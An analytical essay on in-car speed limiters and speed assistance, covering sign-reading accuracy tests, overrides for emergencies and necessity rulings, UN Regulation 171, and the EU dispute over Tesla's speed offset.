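The argument holds up well against the most familiar objection, that a limiter takes away freedom, because it covers only harm to others and only driving that is already illegal. A driver who thinks 50 km/h is too slow for a particular road can take her complaint about the limit to whoever set it. Still, a limiter changes the rule in practice, because it would prevent the small excesses that police often overlook. Some limits might reasonably go up if no car could exceed them, and Petersen and Lippert-Rasmussen point out that a country could raise its limits, require limiters, and still have fewer victims.

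The legal scholar Roger Brownsword has a subtler worry, that people lose part of their moral life when technology prevents them from doing wrong. The philosophers reply that a driver with a limiter still decides how closely to follow, when to overtake and whether to pay attention. They add that nobody would want cars that could smash through the barriers protecting pedestrians, yet on Brownsword's view such cars would be good for drivers' moral agency because they would give drivers one more wrong to refrain from.

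Loss of skill is a more practical concern. A driver who relies on feedback from the pedal to know the limit may stop looking for signs, and may come to treat the limit as the right speed even in fog. This would matter most when the system has the wrong limit, because she would no longer notice. The concern supports keeping the limit on display and telling drivers when it is uncertain, but it is only a weak reason to let them speed.

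Limiters could also make some manoeuvres more dangerous, such as overtaking a lorry when an oncoming car appears. Petersen and Lippert-Rasmussen cite simulator experiments in which drivers with a limiter tended to overtake less, which would partly offset this danger. If overtaking still proved too risky, they would accept a weaker limiter that allows, say, 15 per cent over the limit. Without an override, though, a driver could not go faster than the limiter allows even in a genuine emergency.

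The philosophers estimate that the hardware would cost €186 to €249 per car, not counting software, and this added cost could price some people out of a new car. But the present arrangement is also unequal, because people who cannot afford a car are exposed to speeding drivers without benefiting from driving. About a quarter of road victims are pedestrians or cyclists, who pose little danger to anyone else. Savings on hospitals and emergency services could also help pay for the equipment. Overall, limiters seem fairer than the present arrangement.

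The fourth condition is harder to meet. Petersen and Lippert-Rasmussen compare the strict limiter mainly with systems that only give advice, but a third option is a limiter that drivers can override. If the Council's 20 per cent estimate is right, the strict limiter would achieve between 5 and 30 percentage points more than the one drivers can override. The comparison is rough because the estimates come from different studies, but 5 points would be a small gain for removing the driver's only means of correcting a mistake.

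The first and third conditions both depend on the car having the correct speed limit. A car that reads the limit as 30 where it is 70 prevents lawful driving. Similarly, a rifle that sometimes misidentified an attacker as a bystander would be a much less attractive product.

### Errors where the limit changes

In June 2026 Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, published results from three cars that it had driven about 4,500 miles on real roads, according to Hyde (2026), in *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs*. Thatcham scored each system by the European method, as a share of distance, and also by the share of limit changes that it got right. Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests* gives the results for the worst and best cars:

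| Car | Correct by distance | Correct by limit change |
|---|---|---|
| MG ZS | 91.3% | 74.3% |
| BMW i5 | 98.4% | 90.3% |

The third car was a Tesla Model Y. Thatcham ignored delays of up to two seconds, so these were not simply slow readings.

The two scores can differ this much because most errors end fairly soon, when the car passes another sign or gets the correct limit from its map. For example, if the limit changes 200 times on a 400 km route, a system that gets 50 of those changes wrong and takes 700 metres to recover each time is wrong for 35 km. It scores 91 per cent by distance and passes the European test, although it has failed at one change in four. Long stretches of motorway with a constant limit raise the distance score further without testing the system much.

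Drivers also most need help where the speed limit changes. A driver who has been on the same road for ten minutes usually knows the limit, but one who has just entered a village may not, and people may be crossing in front of her.

All three cars displayed some speed limits that do not exist in Britain, including 5, 10, 15 and 100 mph. A Thatcham engineer quoted in *Thatcham Research Calls for ISA Testing Reform* (Salisbury, 2026) wants manufacturers to filter out such readings, which should be easy. Filtering matters most when the detected limit also sets the adaptive cruise control, because a wrong reading may make the car brake or accelerate unexpectedly. However, a filter cannot catch a believable error, such as applying a 40 mph sign from an adjacent road.

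Three cars are a small sample, although Thatcham says their systems represent about a tenth of those in new cars. The scores also don't separate readings that were too high, when the car fails to help, from readings that were too low, when it interferes with someone driving legally.

### How much authority such a system can have

Suppose half of the wrong readings are too low, and the car intervenes whenever the driver exceeds the limit it has read. Over 100 limit changes, a system like the MG's gets about 26 wrong, 13 of them too low. A careful driver who travels exactly at the limit gets 13 interventions, all of them mistaken. A driver who speeds after half of the changes gets the same 13 plus 37 justified ones, so about a quarter of her interventions are mistaken. With the BMW's accuracy, the careful driver gets five interventions, all mistaken. The speeding driver gets 50, and a tenth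 of them are mistaken.

The same device is therefore much more reliable for drivers who speed a lot than for those who don't. Careful drivers experience almost nothing but its errors, so they have good reason to switch it off.

At these error rates, displaying the limit is harmless enough, and a short warning is tolerable. Resistance in the pedal also seems justified, provided that a slightly harder press overrides it, because the driver can then correct a wrong reading in a second. A limiter with no override is not justified for drivers in general. Even at 99.9 per cent accuracy, in a country with 30 million cars, each passing 20 limit changes a day, cars would hold their drivers below the true limit 300,000 times a day. Most of these errors would delay the driver by a few seconds, but some would happen on motorways with lorries behind.

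The override also affects who can fairly be blamed. The European rules make the driver responsible for her speed, which is reasonable while she can overrule the system. It would make little sense to blame her for driving dangerously slowly if the car prevented her from going faster.

Speed limit readings are more accurate in some places than in others, so the strength of the car's response could vary too. The car could stiffen the pedal firmly where the camera and the map agree, and only flash a light where they conflict or where the limit appears to drop from 70 to 20. European systems already display a question mark when the limit is uncertain, and manufacturers could use the same information to set the pedal's resistance.

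A fixed top speed needs no camera, so it avoids the problem of misread signs. Volvo has limited its new cars to 180 km/h since 2020, and Renault announced the same limit in 2021. Petersen and Lippert-Rasmussen consider a fixed cap of 130 km/h, which would prevent some of the worst speeding. But it wouldn't stop a driver from going through a village at 80 km/h, so they prefer a limiter that follows the local limit.

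Better tests would also help. The engineer quoted by Hyde proposes a pass mark of 90 per cent of limit changes, which the BMW would barely reach. A draft of Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Vehicle Assistance* (2024) awards points for accuracy above 80 per cent by distance and, separately, by event. The MG's system would have earned only the points for distance. In the United States, the insurers' research institute, IIHS, has drafted its own test, the *Intelligent Speed Assistance Test and Rating Protocol* (2026).

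### The law in Europe, Britain and the United States

The European Union has required speed assistance in new types of car since July 2022 and in practically all new cars since July 2024.

The UK government says the system is compulsory only in Northern Ireland, which follows the EU rules, although Autocar and Salisbury both describe it as compulsory throughout the United Kingdom. Manufacturers may leave it out in Great Britain. Road Safety GB's *Government confirms plan to mandate new vehicle safety technologies* (2026) reports that ministers decided in July 2026 to require it there too, along with 17 other technologies. They still had to draft the legislation, and new types of car will have to comply 12 months after it takes effect. The British proposal keeps the override and the off switch.

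People who work on road safety in Britain disagree about whether speed assistance should intervene or only advise the driver. RoadSafe's *Intelligent Speed Assistance in UK vehicles* (2024) describes a study that interviewed 60 of them. About three-quarters wanted speed assistance in British cars, but a third preferred a version that intervenes and another third a version that only advises. Some campaigners want compulsory limiters only for repeat offenders. Jervis, in *Stop dangerous drivers with compulsory speed limiters in their cars*, reports that more than 270,000 people were caught in one year driving over 40 mph in 30 mph zones.

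The United States does not require speed assistance in ordinary cars, but a growing number of states use limiters as a penalty. According to BGR's *Multiple US States Are Considering Mandating Speed-Limiting Devices*, Washington, D.C. started the first such programme in October 2025, for drivers convicted of aggravated reckless driving. Land Line's *Speed limiters are moving beyond trucks* describes several others:

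| Place | Who gets a limiter | Terms | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia | Drivers convicted of severe speeding, reckless driving or street racing | Usually six months | July 2026 |
| Arizona | Some convicted speeders, instead of losing their licence | Must allow 10 mph over the limit for 60 seconds | July 2027 |
| New York City | Drivers with 16 or more speed-camera tickets in a year | 45 days to install it or lose the car's registration | 2027 |
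| Illinois | Drivers who lose their licence after two serious offences in 12 months | Six months to a year | January 2028 |
| Washington State | Drivers convicted of reckless or excessive speeding | Three overrides a month, for up to 150 days | January 2029 |

Maryland's law took effect in October 2026, but 92Q's *Habitual Speeders In Maryland Could Face GPS Based Vehicle Restrictions* reports that officials have until October 2027 to launch the programme. The programme runs until June 2031, when lawmakers will review how well it has worked.

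A strict limiter is easier to justify for speeding offenders than for the general public. They have shown that they speed, so more of the interventions will be justified. The usual alternative is a suspended licence, which restricts them far more and which many ignore. Given the choice, offenders tend to prefer the limiter to a licence that only lets them drive to work, according to *States Are Forcing Speed-Limiter Devices on 'Super Speeders'* (Hurd, 2026).

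Virginia had fitted the devices for only about 100 drivers by November 2026, too few to show any effect on crashes, but their use has revealed a flaw in the design. The driver can exceed the limit by 5 mph for 30 seconds, twice per trip. Each use gains about 67 metres on a car travelling at the limit, which may be enough for merging. But some users report that the device places them on the wrong road, and Hurd gives the example of a car on a 65 mph highway that the device places on a 35 mph street. The override would let that driver go only 40 mph. The device cannot apply the brakes, so the car would slow gradually, but the driver could not get back up to the speed of the traffic. An override meant to cover the device's mistakes would have to lift the limit completely for a short time, and the device could record each use for the court.

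## Which emergencies justify exceeding the speed limit?

Drivers sometimes have a good reason to exceed a speed limit that the car has read correctly. A driver may need a few seconds of extra speed to escape a collision, or may be taking a seriously ill passenger to hospital. Drivers also often say that everyone around them is going faster. These claims differ in how long the speeding lasts and who bears the risk, so one rule for all of them would work badly.

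### A few seconds to escape a collision

Suppose a driver is doing 100 km/h, the speed limit, as she overtakes a lorry doing 80. To pass it and pull in safely, she has to gain 60 metres on it. She has gained 35 when an oncoming car appears 200 metres ahead, also doing 100. If she keeps to the limit, she needs another 4.5 seconds, in which the two cars would together cover 250 metres, so they will crash unless the other driver brakes. If she accelerates at 2 metres per second squared, she reaches 121 km/h and is back in her lane in just under three seconds, when the cars have together covered about 170 metres. If she brakes hard, she will stop on the wrong side of the road before she has dropped back behind the lorry.

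*Ethics of automated vehicles* (Reed, Leiman and colleagues, 2021) reviews what people told the Law Commission of England and Wales when it asked whether automated cars should ever speed. Some respondents accepted speeding to finish an overtake, and some proposed a maximum of 5 or 10 seconds. Others said a driver should never begin a manoeuvre that needs excess speed, or should abandon it. That is good advice for software planning an overtake but doesn't help a driver who has already misjudged one. She faces an imminent collision that she cannot avoid within the limit, so Gerdes's principle would also allow the extra speed, provided it endangers nobody else.

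This exception has very little downside, since the speeding lasts only seconds. The driver has to be able to override the limiter by pressing the accelerator, though, because a driver in this position has no time to look for a button. The override also has to allow enough speed. With only the extra 5 mph that Virginia's limiters allow, she would get back into her lane about a tenth of a second before the oncoming car reached her.

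### Keeping up with faster traffic

Some of the Law Commission's respondents wanted automated cars to match the speed of surrounding traffic, because a slow car frustrates other drivers and may provoke them into dangerous overtaking. Reed and colleagues also cite Goodall's finding that other vehicles rear-end automated cars 4.8 times as often as they rear-end human-driven cars. But Goodall thinks the likely cause is where and when automated cars stop at junctions, so the figure is weak evidence about the risk to cars that merely keep to the limit.

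The evidence against this exception is better. The 2019 review by Elvik, Vadeby and colleagues found that an individual driver's risk rises with her own speed, and keeping up with other cars does not make a car less dangerous to a pedestrian it hits. The exception would also let every driver match the rest, so nobody would have to slow down. Several respondents feared that any tolerance would become the real limit.

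*New York City Intelligent Speed Assistance Pilot Evaluation* (Yahoodik, Epstein and colleagues, 2024) covers city vehicles with a device that stops the driver accelerating once she exceeds the limit by a set margin. In 270 vehicles, the share of driving time spent more than 11 mph over the limit fell by 64 per cent. The driver can press a button to suspend the device for 15 seconds, which the trade magazine *Automotive Fleet* describes as useful for merging or keeping up with traffic.

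Streetsblog NYC's *City workers drove slower in speed governor pilot* (2023) highlighted the hundreds of times drivers pressed that button in the first months, when 50 cars had the device. The Department of Citywide Administrative Services, which runs the city's fleet, counted about 600 presses, mostly in the early weeks while drivers were trying it out. That is about 12 presses per car, covering two and a half hours of driving in all. If the device had regularly left drivers in danger, they would presumably have pressed the button far more often. The margin above the limit probably helped. The department did not yet know why drivers had used the button.

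Keeping pace with traffic for a whole journey is therefore a poor reason to exceed the limit. Merging is a better reason, because it is brief and a large difference in speed from other traffic is dangerous during the merge. Some respondents also wanted cars to slow down gently where the limit drops. Slowing from 100 to 70 km/h at 1.5 metres per second squared takes less than six seconds, so even a 10-second allowance would cover it.

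### The drive to hospital

A driver who travels ten kilometres through town at 70 km/h instead of 50 takes about 8.6 minutes instead of 12, saving about 3.4 minutes. On real streets she saves less, because she still has to slow down for junctions and queues.

We can estimate the risk that speeding poses to other people by assuming that ordinary driving causes five deaths per billion kilometres. A 10 km trip at 50 km/h then has a one in 20 million chance of killing someone. Under the power model, with Nilsson's exponent of 4 for fatal crashes, driving 40 per cent faster multiplies that risk by 3.8, which adds about a one in 7 million chance of a death.

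The benefit depends on the patient. Jon Nicholl and colleagues studied about 10,000 ambulance patients in England with potentially life-threatening conditions, and reported in 2007 that an extra ten kilometres to hospital was associated with roughly one more death per 100 patients. Distance may not be the cause, because people who live far from a hospital may differ in other ways. But if it was the cause, and those ten kilometres took 12 minutes, then arriving 3.4 minutes sooner would save about one life in 350 journeys.

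The expected gain is about 20,000 times the extra risk. This comparison understates the danger because it leaves out injuries and treats the driver as calm, when she is probably frightened and keeps looking at her passenger. But even if she were a hundred times as dangerous as the model predicts, the expected gain would still be 200 times the expected loss of life. The risk therefore seems well worth taking for a patient whose life is in danger. If the passenger only has a broken wrist, the same drive puts strangers at risk with almost no benefit to the passenger.

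A better objection is that she could call an ambulance, an option GenEth's hospital case left out. Its crew can start treatment on arrival and continue it on the way, whereas a driver can do nothing for a passenger who stops breathing. If the ambulance arrives within eight minutes, treatment starts sooner than it would at the end of a 70 km/h drive, but if it takes 25, driving may well be better.

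### What courts require

Courts in several countries accept that an emergency can justify speeding, under the defence of necessity. Article 17 of the Swiss Criminal Code sets three conditions:

1. The danger is immediate.
2. The person cannot avert it in any other way.
3. The act protects a more important interest than the one it harms.

Swiss courts also require proportion, meaning that the driver must endanger others as little as possible.

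The English version of the defence applies when circumstances forced someone to drive as they did to avoid death or serious injury to themselves or another person (*Regina v Conway*, Court of Appeal, 1988). The driver must reasonably believe in the threat and respond to it reasonably and proportionately, according to the headnote of *Fuzeta v. Attorney-General* (2003), in which the Supreme Court of Gibraltar applied the defence to careless driving. In England, the prosecution must disprove the defence once the driver has raised it (*Director of Public Prosecutions v Mullally*).

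In a Swiss case, a man was driving on a motorway at night when his wife, who had heart disease and had forgotten her tablets, felt pressure in her chest and began struggling to breathe. A speed camera recorded him at 200 km/h, 80 km/h over the limit. The Obergericht des Kantons Zürich (2022), the canton's high court, acquitted him, finding that the conditions for the defence were only just met. The prosecutor had argued that anyone driving that fast endangers lives himself, so he cannot be protecting a more important interest. The judges held that the danger to his wife was concrete, while the danger to others was only abstract, since the road was dry, traffic was light and a motorway has no pedestrians or oncoming cars.

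The second condition was the weakest part of his case. He was driving home to fetch her medicine, although there was a hospital about 11 km away and home was roughly three times as far. At a legal 120 km/h, the hospital was less than six minutes away, while home was about ten minutes away even at 200 km/h. His reasons were that he didn't know the way to the hospital and expected a long wait there. The judges found these reasons somewhat odd but accepted that he believed them, and Swiss courts don't demand too much of people choosing under time pressure.

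Other courts have been stricter about whether the driver had an alternative to speeding. In the Scottish case *Moss v. Howdle* (1997), which Casemine summarises, a driver sped to the next motorway services after his passenger cried out in pain. The court held that necessity can cover a medical emergency, including a companion's, but it upheld the conviction because he could have pulled over to find out what was wrong. Verkehrsrecht aktuell's *Rechtfertigung der Geschwindigkeitsüberschreitung durch Notstand* (2021) reports that a German court rejected the defence for a doctor whose pregnant wife was in mortal danger. He expected an ambulance to take 15 minutes and wanted to spare the ambulance service during the pandemic, but the court thought he should have called one. An Austrian rule published by JUSLINE also denies the defence to drivers who never checked whether an ambulance was available.

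### How could the car know?

A hospital destination in the navigation system is a poor sign of an emergency. Nurses, visitors and people with routine appointments drive to hospitals every day, and anyone in a hurry could enter a hospital's address. A car that relied on this sign would also have missed the man in Zurich, who was driving home.

An emergency button is quicker and works for any destination. Pressing it shows only that the driver wants to go faster, so it needs a limit on its use or a later check. Limiters for convicted speeders in Washington State may have such a button, and, according to the Seattle broadcaster KIRO 7, its use can be reported to the authorities.

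A call to the emergency services provides much better evidence. A dispatcher can ask about the symptoms, say how far away the nearest ambulance is and tell the driver whether to stop and wait for it. A hands-free call takes a minute or so, and the driver can keep moving while she makes it. The call also deals with the question on which the Scottish and German drivers lost. But dispatchers may be reluctant to approve speeding, and some roads have no phone signal, so a car should not require the call before it lets the driver go faster.

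The remaining option is to let the driver override the system by pressing the accelerator, without giving a reason, as European cars do. The car doesn't have to detect a medical emergency, and the driver can also use the override when an overtake has gone wrong. The system can keep warning the driver during the override. The man in Zurich said he had meant to do about 150 km/h and hadn't noticed how fast his son's 600-horsepower car was going. A stiff pedal that he could push through, and a warning as his speed rose, might have let him hurry without reaching 200 km/h.

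### Wrongful refusals, abuse and later review

Some drivers will lie about having an emergency. German police stopped a woman driving at 124 km/h in a 60 km/h zone who said she was going to hospital because a numb thumb had given her a panic attack. An ambulance crew could not confirm her symptoms, according to Ddorf-Aktuell's *Düsseldorf*.

On the rough figures above, refusing to let one driver with a dying passenger speed leads to as many deaths as 20,000 needless trips at 70 km/h. Two trips a day for 50 years comes to 36,500 trips, so if one driver in ten ever has such an emergency, there is one emergency for every 365,000 trips. Needless speeding on about one trip in 18 would then cancel the benefit of an unrestricted override, and plenty of drivers speed more often than that. The override should therefore be easy to use briefly but harder to use habitually, for instance by making the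 driver keep pressing against a stiff pedal.

Later review by a court could deter some of the abuse. Judges can look at medical records, question the passenger and ask why nobody called an ambulance, none of which a car can do in the seconds it has. They still can't always find out what happened. The Zurich judges conceded that nobody could establish afterwards whether the wife's life had been in danger, and they gave her husband the benefit of the doubt. The case took almost two years and cost the public nearly 13,000 francs. Fear of punishment may also slow down people who have a real emergency. The husband told investigators that he kept to the limit after the camera flashed, though his wife was no better, because he didn't want to go to prison. (The judges suspected that he was understating his speed.)

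Reviewing the driver's decision afterwards is still better than leaving it to the car, because a court can overturn a fine, but a patient can't get back the time she loses when software misjudges her condition. The review would be more reliable if the car recorded emergency calls and long overrides. It need not record overrides of a few seconds.

### Reed and colleagues' goal functions

Reed and colleagues ask the same question about automated cars at Levels 3 to 5, where no supervising driver can decide to break the rule. They doubt that anyone could write a complete list of exceptions, because the situations vary endlessly and the experts they consulted disagreed even about speeding and mounting the kerb. They don't think a car could learn the exceptions from examples either, because dangerous situations are too rare in the data and a system trained this way could not provide a court with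 an explanation for breaking a rule.

They propose that governments define an "ethical goal function", a formula that scores how good or bad a course of action is for everyone it affects. It would work roughly as follows:

1. An international body such as UNECE agrees on the framework, and each country sets its own values after consulting the public.
2. Researchers test the function in simulation.
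3. Manufacturers build cars that choose the action with the highest score. For speed, the car would consider the collision risk, the road, the weather and the other people nearby.
4. After a crash, the manufacturer uses the function to show why the car acted as it did, and the government revises the values if the public finds the results unacceptable.

Safety would come before comfort and travel time. Owners could not change the function, because a setting that favours the passengers might cause a pedestrian's death. Reed and colleagues would rather apply the function all the time than only in emergencies, since nobody can define in advance what counts as an emergency.

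The proposal leaves a moral choice to people whom voters can remove, which is better than leaving it to each manufacturer. But Reed and colleagues don't supply a function or any of its values. If experts can't agree on whether a car may speed to finish an overtake, they are unlikely to find it easier to agree on how many points a minute of delay is worth. A car that recalculates its best speed at every moment would also be harder to predict than one that keeps to the limit, and Reed and colleagues themselves stress that road users depend on being able to predict what a car will do.

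The listed factors for choosing a speed all concern the road and the traffic, so a function restricted to them would keep the car at the limit even on a drive to hospital with a passenger having a heart attack. To take her condition into account, the car would need information about how ill she was from the people inside or from a dispatcher.

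## Should the car itself drive above the limit when the driver asks it to?

A driver who overrides a speed limiter must keep pressing the accelerator to stay above the limit, but a driver control assistance system (DCAS), which steers and controls the speed under her supervision, can keep the car above the limit for her. She might set it to 60 km/h on a street where the limit is 50, or use a speed offset, a setting that adds a margin to every limit the car detects. With an offset of 10 per cent, the car does up to 55 km/h where the limit is 50 and 33 where it is 30.

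Speeding puts a pedestrian in as much danger whether the driver presses the pedal or sets an offset that lets the car exceed the limit. But a driver who speeds with her foot has to keep pressing, which reminds her what she is doing, whereas she only has to set an offset once. She may have set it weeks ago with an empty motorway in mind, and it still applies when she drives past a school. An offset also makes a poor emergency override, which should be quick to use and tiresome to keep up. Nobody has time to find a menu when an overtake goes wrong, and once the offset is set, keeping it on takes no effort.

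### Who answers for the speeding?

The case for letting the car speed is that the driver chose it. The American carmaker Tesla, whose speed offset caused a long dispute in Europe, holds that the human driver is ultimately in control and can take over at any time, according to InsideEVs. The driver picks the margin, sees the detected limit on the screen and can brake. She could also have reached the same speed with the accelerator, and carmakers aren't blamed for fitting one. The detected limit is sometimes wrong, and the driver may be the only one who knows the correct limit.

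The opposing view is that the maker has built a tool for breaking the law. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) wrote in *Car industry piling on the pressure* (2023) that "no assisted or automated driving system should enable law-breaking".

The comparison with the accelerator is the weakest part of Tesla's case. Drivers need an accelerator for every lawful journey, but an offset above the limit has hardly any lawful use. It can correct for a limit the car has read too low, but the driver can also do that with the pedal or by setting a speed for that road. Petersen and Lippert-Rasmussen's argument for speed limiters applies more easily to the offset, because removing it takes away no significant lawful use.

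Blaming the driver doesn't clear the maker either, because both can be responsible for the same crash. A rule about who is responsible for speeding also doesn't itself slow the car. It might deter the driver from choosing an offset above the limit, but many people already speed despite fines.

### What UN Regulation 171 allows

The UN's rules for DCAS fall between these two positions. A driver may set a speed above the limit, but not a standing margin. These are the main provisions on speed in the original version of the regulation from UNECE:

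- The system shall aim to determine the speed limit for the car's lane, and shall display the limit it has determined continuously.
- It shall not drive faster than the "current maximum speed", which comes either from the detected limit or from a maximum that the driver sets.
- It may not assist above the highest speed limit in the country.
- When the car exceeds the detected limit, the system shall give at least a visual signal "for an appropriate duration".
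- When the detected limit changes, it shall give at least a sound or vibration, which the driver may switch off permanently.
- If the new limit is below the current maximum, the maximum drops to the new limit automatically. A manufacturer may let the driver confirm or reject a change first.
- The system "shall not enable the driver to set a default offset" above the detected limit.
- The driver can override the system temporarily with the brake, accelerator, steering or transmission.

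Suppose two drivers are doing 60 km/h in a 50 zone. One set her speed to 60, and the other set an offset of 20 per cent above the limit. When the limit falls to 30, the first car slows to 30 unless it lets her reject the change and she does. The second car slows only to 36. Unlike the first driver, the second can keep speeding without deciding to do so again.

The ban on offsets is sensible, but these provisions don't stop a driver from setting 60 km/h on a 30 km/h street, which is far more dangerous than an offset of 10 per cent. The car would give her a visual signal and keep the setting until it detected a change to another limit below 60 km/h.

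### The two options of 2023

ETSC reports that in June 2023, while a UN task force was drafting the regulation, industry groups wanted drivers to be free to set any speed on any type of road. ETSC wanted the systems to comply with speed limits at all times, but the task force left that requirement out of its draft. Frank Mütze of ETSC called it "extremely reckless" to let a car change lanes by itself on a country road at twice the speed limit.

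That September the task force asked its parent body, the UN working party on automated vehicles, to choose between two options. It seems option 1 left the choice of speed to the driver and option 2 had the system enforce the detected limit, judging by the arguments in GlobalAutoRegs' *Assessment of speed variance* (2023), which reproduces part of the session report.

OICA, the carmakers' international association, wanted the driver to decide, arguing that only the driver could deal with misread limits, poor infrastructure, ambiguous situations, the flow of traffic and inaccurate speedometers. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre presented research linking a wide spread of speeds on a road to more crashes. Its representative concluded that managing the speed of all vehicles works better than managing the speed of a selected few, a conclusion that favoured option 1. France, Germany,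 Japan and the United Kingdom also supported option 1.

ETSC saw no justification for letting drivers set a speed above the limit. As a compromise between the two options, it proposed that the system keep the car to the limit unless the driver pressed the accelerator. Norway supported option 2. Its representative regarded DCAS as a stopgap until automated driving arrives, and said that postponing the question of speed limits would not help. Sweden reserved its final view until it could assess the whole system.

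The working party chose option 1 and noted the objections of Norway and ETSC. The European Commission and the United Kingdom were still commenting on the speed provisions in late November, according to drafting papers listed by UNECE. The final text includes the national maximum and the ban on default offsets, so the carmakers got less than they had asked for in June.

ETSC's compromise seems the better design. It deals with most of OICA's list, because a driver who knows that the limit is wrong can press the pedal. The research on varying speeds is a weaker reason for option 1 than it looks. A few law-abiding cars may widen the spread of speeds at first, but the same argument would count against slowing any single car. The evidence already discussed also indicates that a driver's risk rises with her own speed.

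### Tesla's system in Europe

Tesla's system, then called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), was much more capable than most DCAS. Despite the name, it is a Level 2 system, although the driver may take her hands off the wheel.

On 10 April 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, gave it a provisional national approval meant for new technology that doesn't fit the existing rules, according to Europa Press' *Grupo de seguridad de la UE pide retrasar la votación* (2026). Other EU countries could recognise that approval individually, but EU-wide approval requires a vote by a committee of national experts.

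Two functions in the European version could take the car above the detected limit. Speed Offset let the driver raise the maximum by up to 50 per cent. Contextual Max Speed adjusts the maximum automatically, based on what the cameras detect around the car. The Finnish transport agency, Traficom, says it adapts to other traffic when the detected limit is uncertain or inaccurate.

Electrek, citing emails that Reuters obtained, reports that an investigator at the Swedish Transport Agency wrote on 15 April that he was "quite surprised" to learn that Tesla allowed the system to speed. According to TechCentral.ie's *Tesla’s Christmas wish*, Sweden's Transport Administration later wrote that the EU should not approve the system unless Tesla removed its ability to exceed speed limits. In June the agency that represents Sweden on the EU committee said it was still working out a national position.

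An Estonian transport official took the opposite view in a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal (2026), saying that speeding remained a concern but that Estonia had approved the system because the driver retains ultimate responsibility. Denmark's road authority also said that drivers bear full responsibility for keeping to the limit, according to Just Auto. Holding the driver responsible settles who gets the fine, but it doesn't answer the Swedish objection that the car should not be able to speed at all.

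The Straits Times' *Tesla’s supervised self-driving system often misreads speed limits, Belgian safety group finds* (2026) reports that Johanna.be, a Belgian group that campaigns for pedestrians and cyclists, drove one of the cars for about 400 km over three days in July. The car exceeded the limit on most of the 30 km/h stretches around Brussels, averaging 44 km/h. The screen showed that the system had recognised the 30 km/h signs but often displayed a limit of 50. The car also tried to overtake cyclists where that is illegal, although the group found it generally cautious and courteous around pedestrians and cyclists. A spokesperson for the Flemish transport ministry, which had approved the system, replied that the driver "remains 100 per cent responsible".

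Three days of driving by a campaign group is a small test. According to Auto.cz's *Tesla FSD znovu naráží na rychlostní limity*, the group used neither Speed Offset nor Contextual Max Speed, so the car sped because it got the limit wrong. The result still weakens the argument from the driver's choice, because a driver who believed the screen would have thought she was driving legally. A misread limit could also combine with a speed offset. With the offset at 50 per cent, a car that mistook a 30 km/h street for a 50 km/h street would have had a maximum of 75 km/h.

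In a position paper published on 29 September and announced in *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026), ETSC asked the EU to reject both speed functions, though not the whole system. Its case against Speed Offset is mainly legal. The function does what the ban on default offsets forbids, and ETSC says the Dutch exemption did not cover it. ETSC also claims that Tesla never asked for such an exemption, as Mannes reports in *Un groupe de sécurité exhorte l'UE à rejeter le système FSD*. Tesla's *Article 39*, a web page setting out its safety case, supports this claim, since none of the five requests it lists mentions an offset.

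The fifth request does cover Contextual Max Speed, since it would let the system match surrounding traffic even above the detected limit. Here ETSC's objection is more about safety than law. It accepts that road layout and markings can help a car work out the limit, but it doesn't want the car to speed because other drivers do. That seems right in most cases, because a line of cars doing 45 is poor evidence that the limit is 45. Traffic can sometimes expose an error, though. If the car reads 30 and everyone around it is doing 110, it has almost certainly misread the sign. The system could then tell the driver that the limit is uncertain and let her set the speed.

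### From 50 per cent to 10

Germany's authorities would support EU approval only if Tesla reduced the offset and changed the name "Full Self-Driving", which they considered misleading. (Germany had backed the permissive option in 2023, as had France, which also raised concerns about speeding.) In October Tesla renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe. *Tesla schimbă regulile pentru șoferii din Europa* reports that on 3 November RDW confirmed an update cutting the largest offset from 50 to 10 per cent. The offset also returns to zero each time the car starts. UA.News' *Tesla limits driver-assistance speeding in Europe* adds that other speed-related functions are now off by default, although RDW did not specify which.

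On a 30 km/h street, the highest speed a driver can get from the offset fell from 45 km/h to 33 km/h. Suppose a child steps out 13 metres ahead and the car starts braking one second later, at 8 metres per second squared.

| Speed | Distance covered before braking | Speed at the child | Time to drive 1 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 8.3 m | 0 km/h | 120 seconds |
| 33 km/h | 9.2 m | 17 km/h | 109 seconds |
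| 45 km/h | 12.5 m | 44 km/h | 80 seconds |

The software may react in less than a second, which would help at all three speeds. Even so, the cut in speed removes most of the danger. Driving at the remaining 10 per cent above the limit saves the driver 11 seconds per kilometre, but in this example the car hits the child at 17 km/h instead of stopping just short of her.

The offset still applies to every new limit until the driver switches the car off, although Tesla might argue that it is no longer a "default" because she now has to choose it afresh on each journey. The UN rule also has no exception for small margins. A better defence of the 10 per cent is that speedometers tend to read high, so a car showing 33 may really be doing 31 or so. But the regulation already allows technically reasonable tolerances, which the manufacturer declares to the authorities, so a setting for the driver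 is unnecessary.

The EU committee discussed the system in June and October but had not voted on it as of 5 December 2026. ecomento's *EU verschiebt Beratungen über Zulassung von Teslas Fahrassistenzsystem* (2026) reports that the European Commission moved the next meeting from 1 to 15 December. TechCentral.ie says the draft agenda lists the item "with possible vote", the first time a vote has appeared there.

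Approval needs at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing 65 per cent of the EU's population. Twelve countries, the largest of them Italy, had approved the system nationally by late November, according to Antena 3's *Sistemul Tesla care permite mașinilor să vireze, să frâneze și să accelereze*. Germany has said it will vote in favour, while France says it won't authorise the system as it stands. If the committee rejects it, the Dutch approval would lapse after six months and the other countries would have to withdraw theirs.

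### What the safety data can show

RDW bases its case on more than 18 months of assessment. Its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* (June 2026) describes over 1,000 test runs that RDW carried out on tracks and public roads, and data from 1.8 million kilometres that cars with the system had driven in Europe. RDW compared those cars with recent Teslas that lacked the system, and its own experts reviewed Tesla's statistics. A Reuters report, cited in newmobility.news' *Sweden asks EU to reject Tesla FSD over speeding issues* (2026), alleged that Tesla had given European regulators misleading safety data. RDW also requires Tesla to report monthly instead of yearly.

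In its statement on the April approval, RDW called the system safer than other driver assistance systems. By June it had changed this to "at least as safe". It added that nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands with the system "without any relevant incidents", but did not define "relevant".

That distance is too short to say much about deaths. At five deaths per billion kilometres, the rate assumed earlier for ordinary driving, we would expect about 0.12 deaths in 24 million kilometres. Even if the system were five times as deadly, there would be a better than even chance of seeing none.

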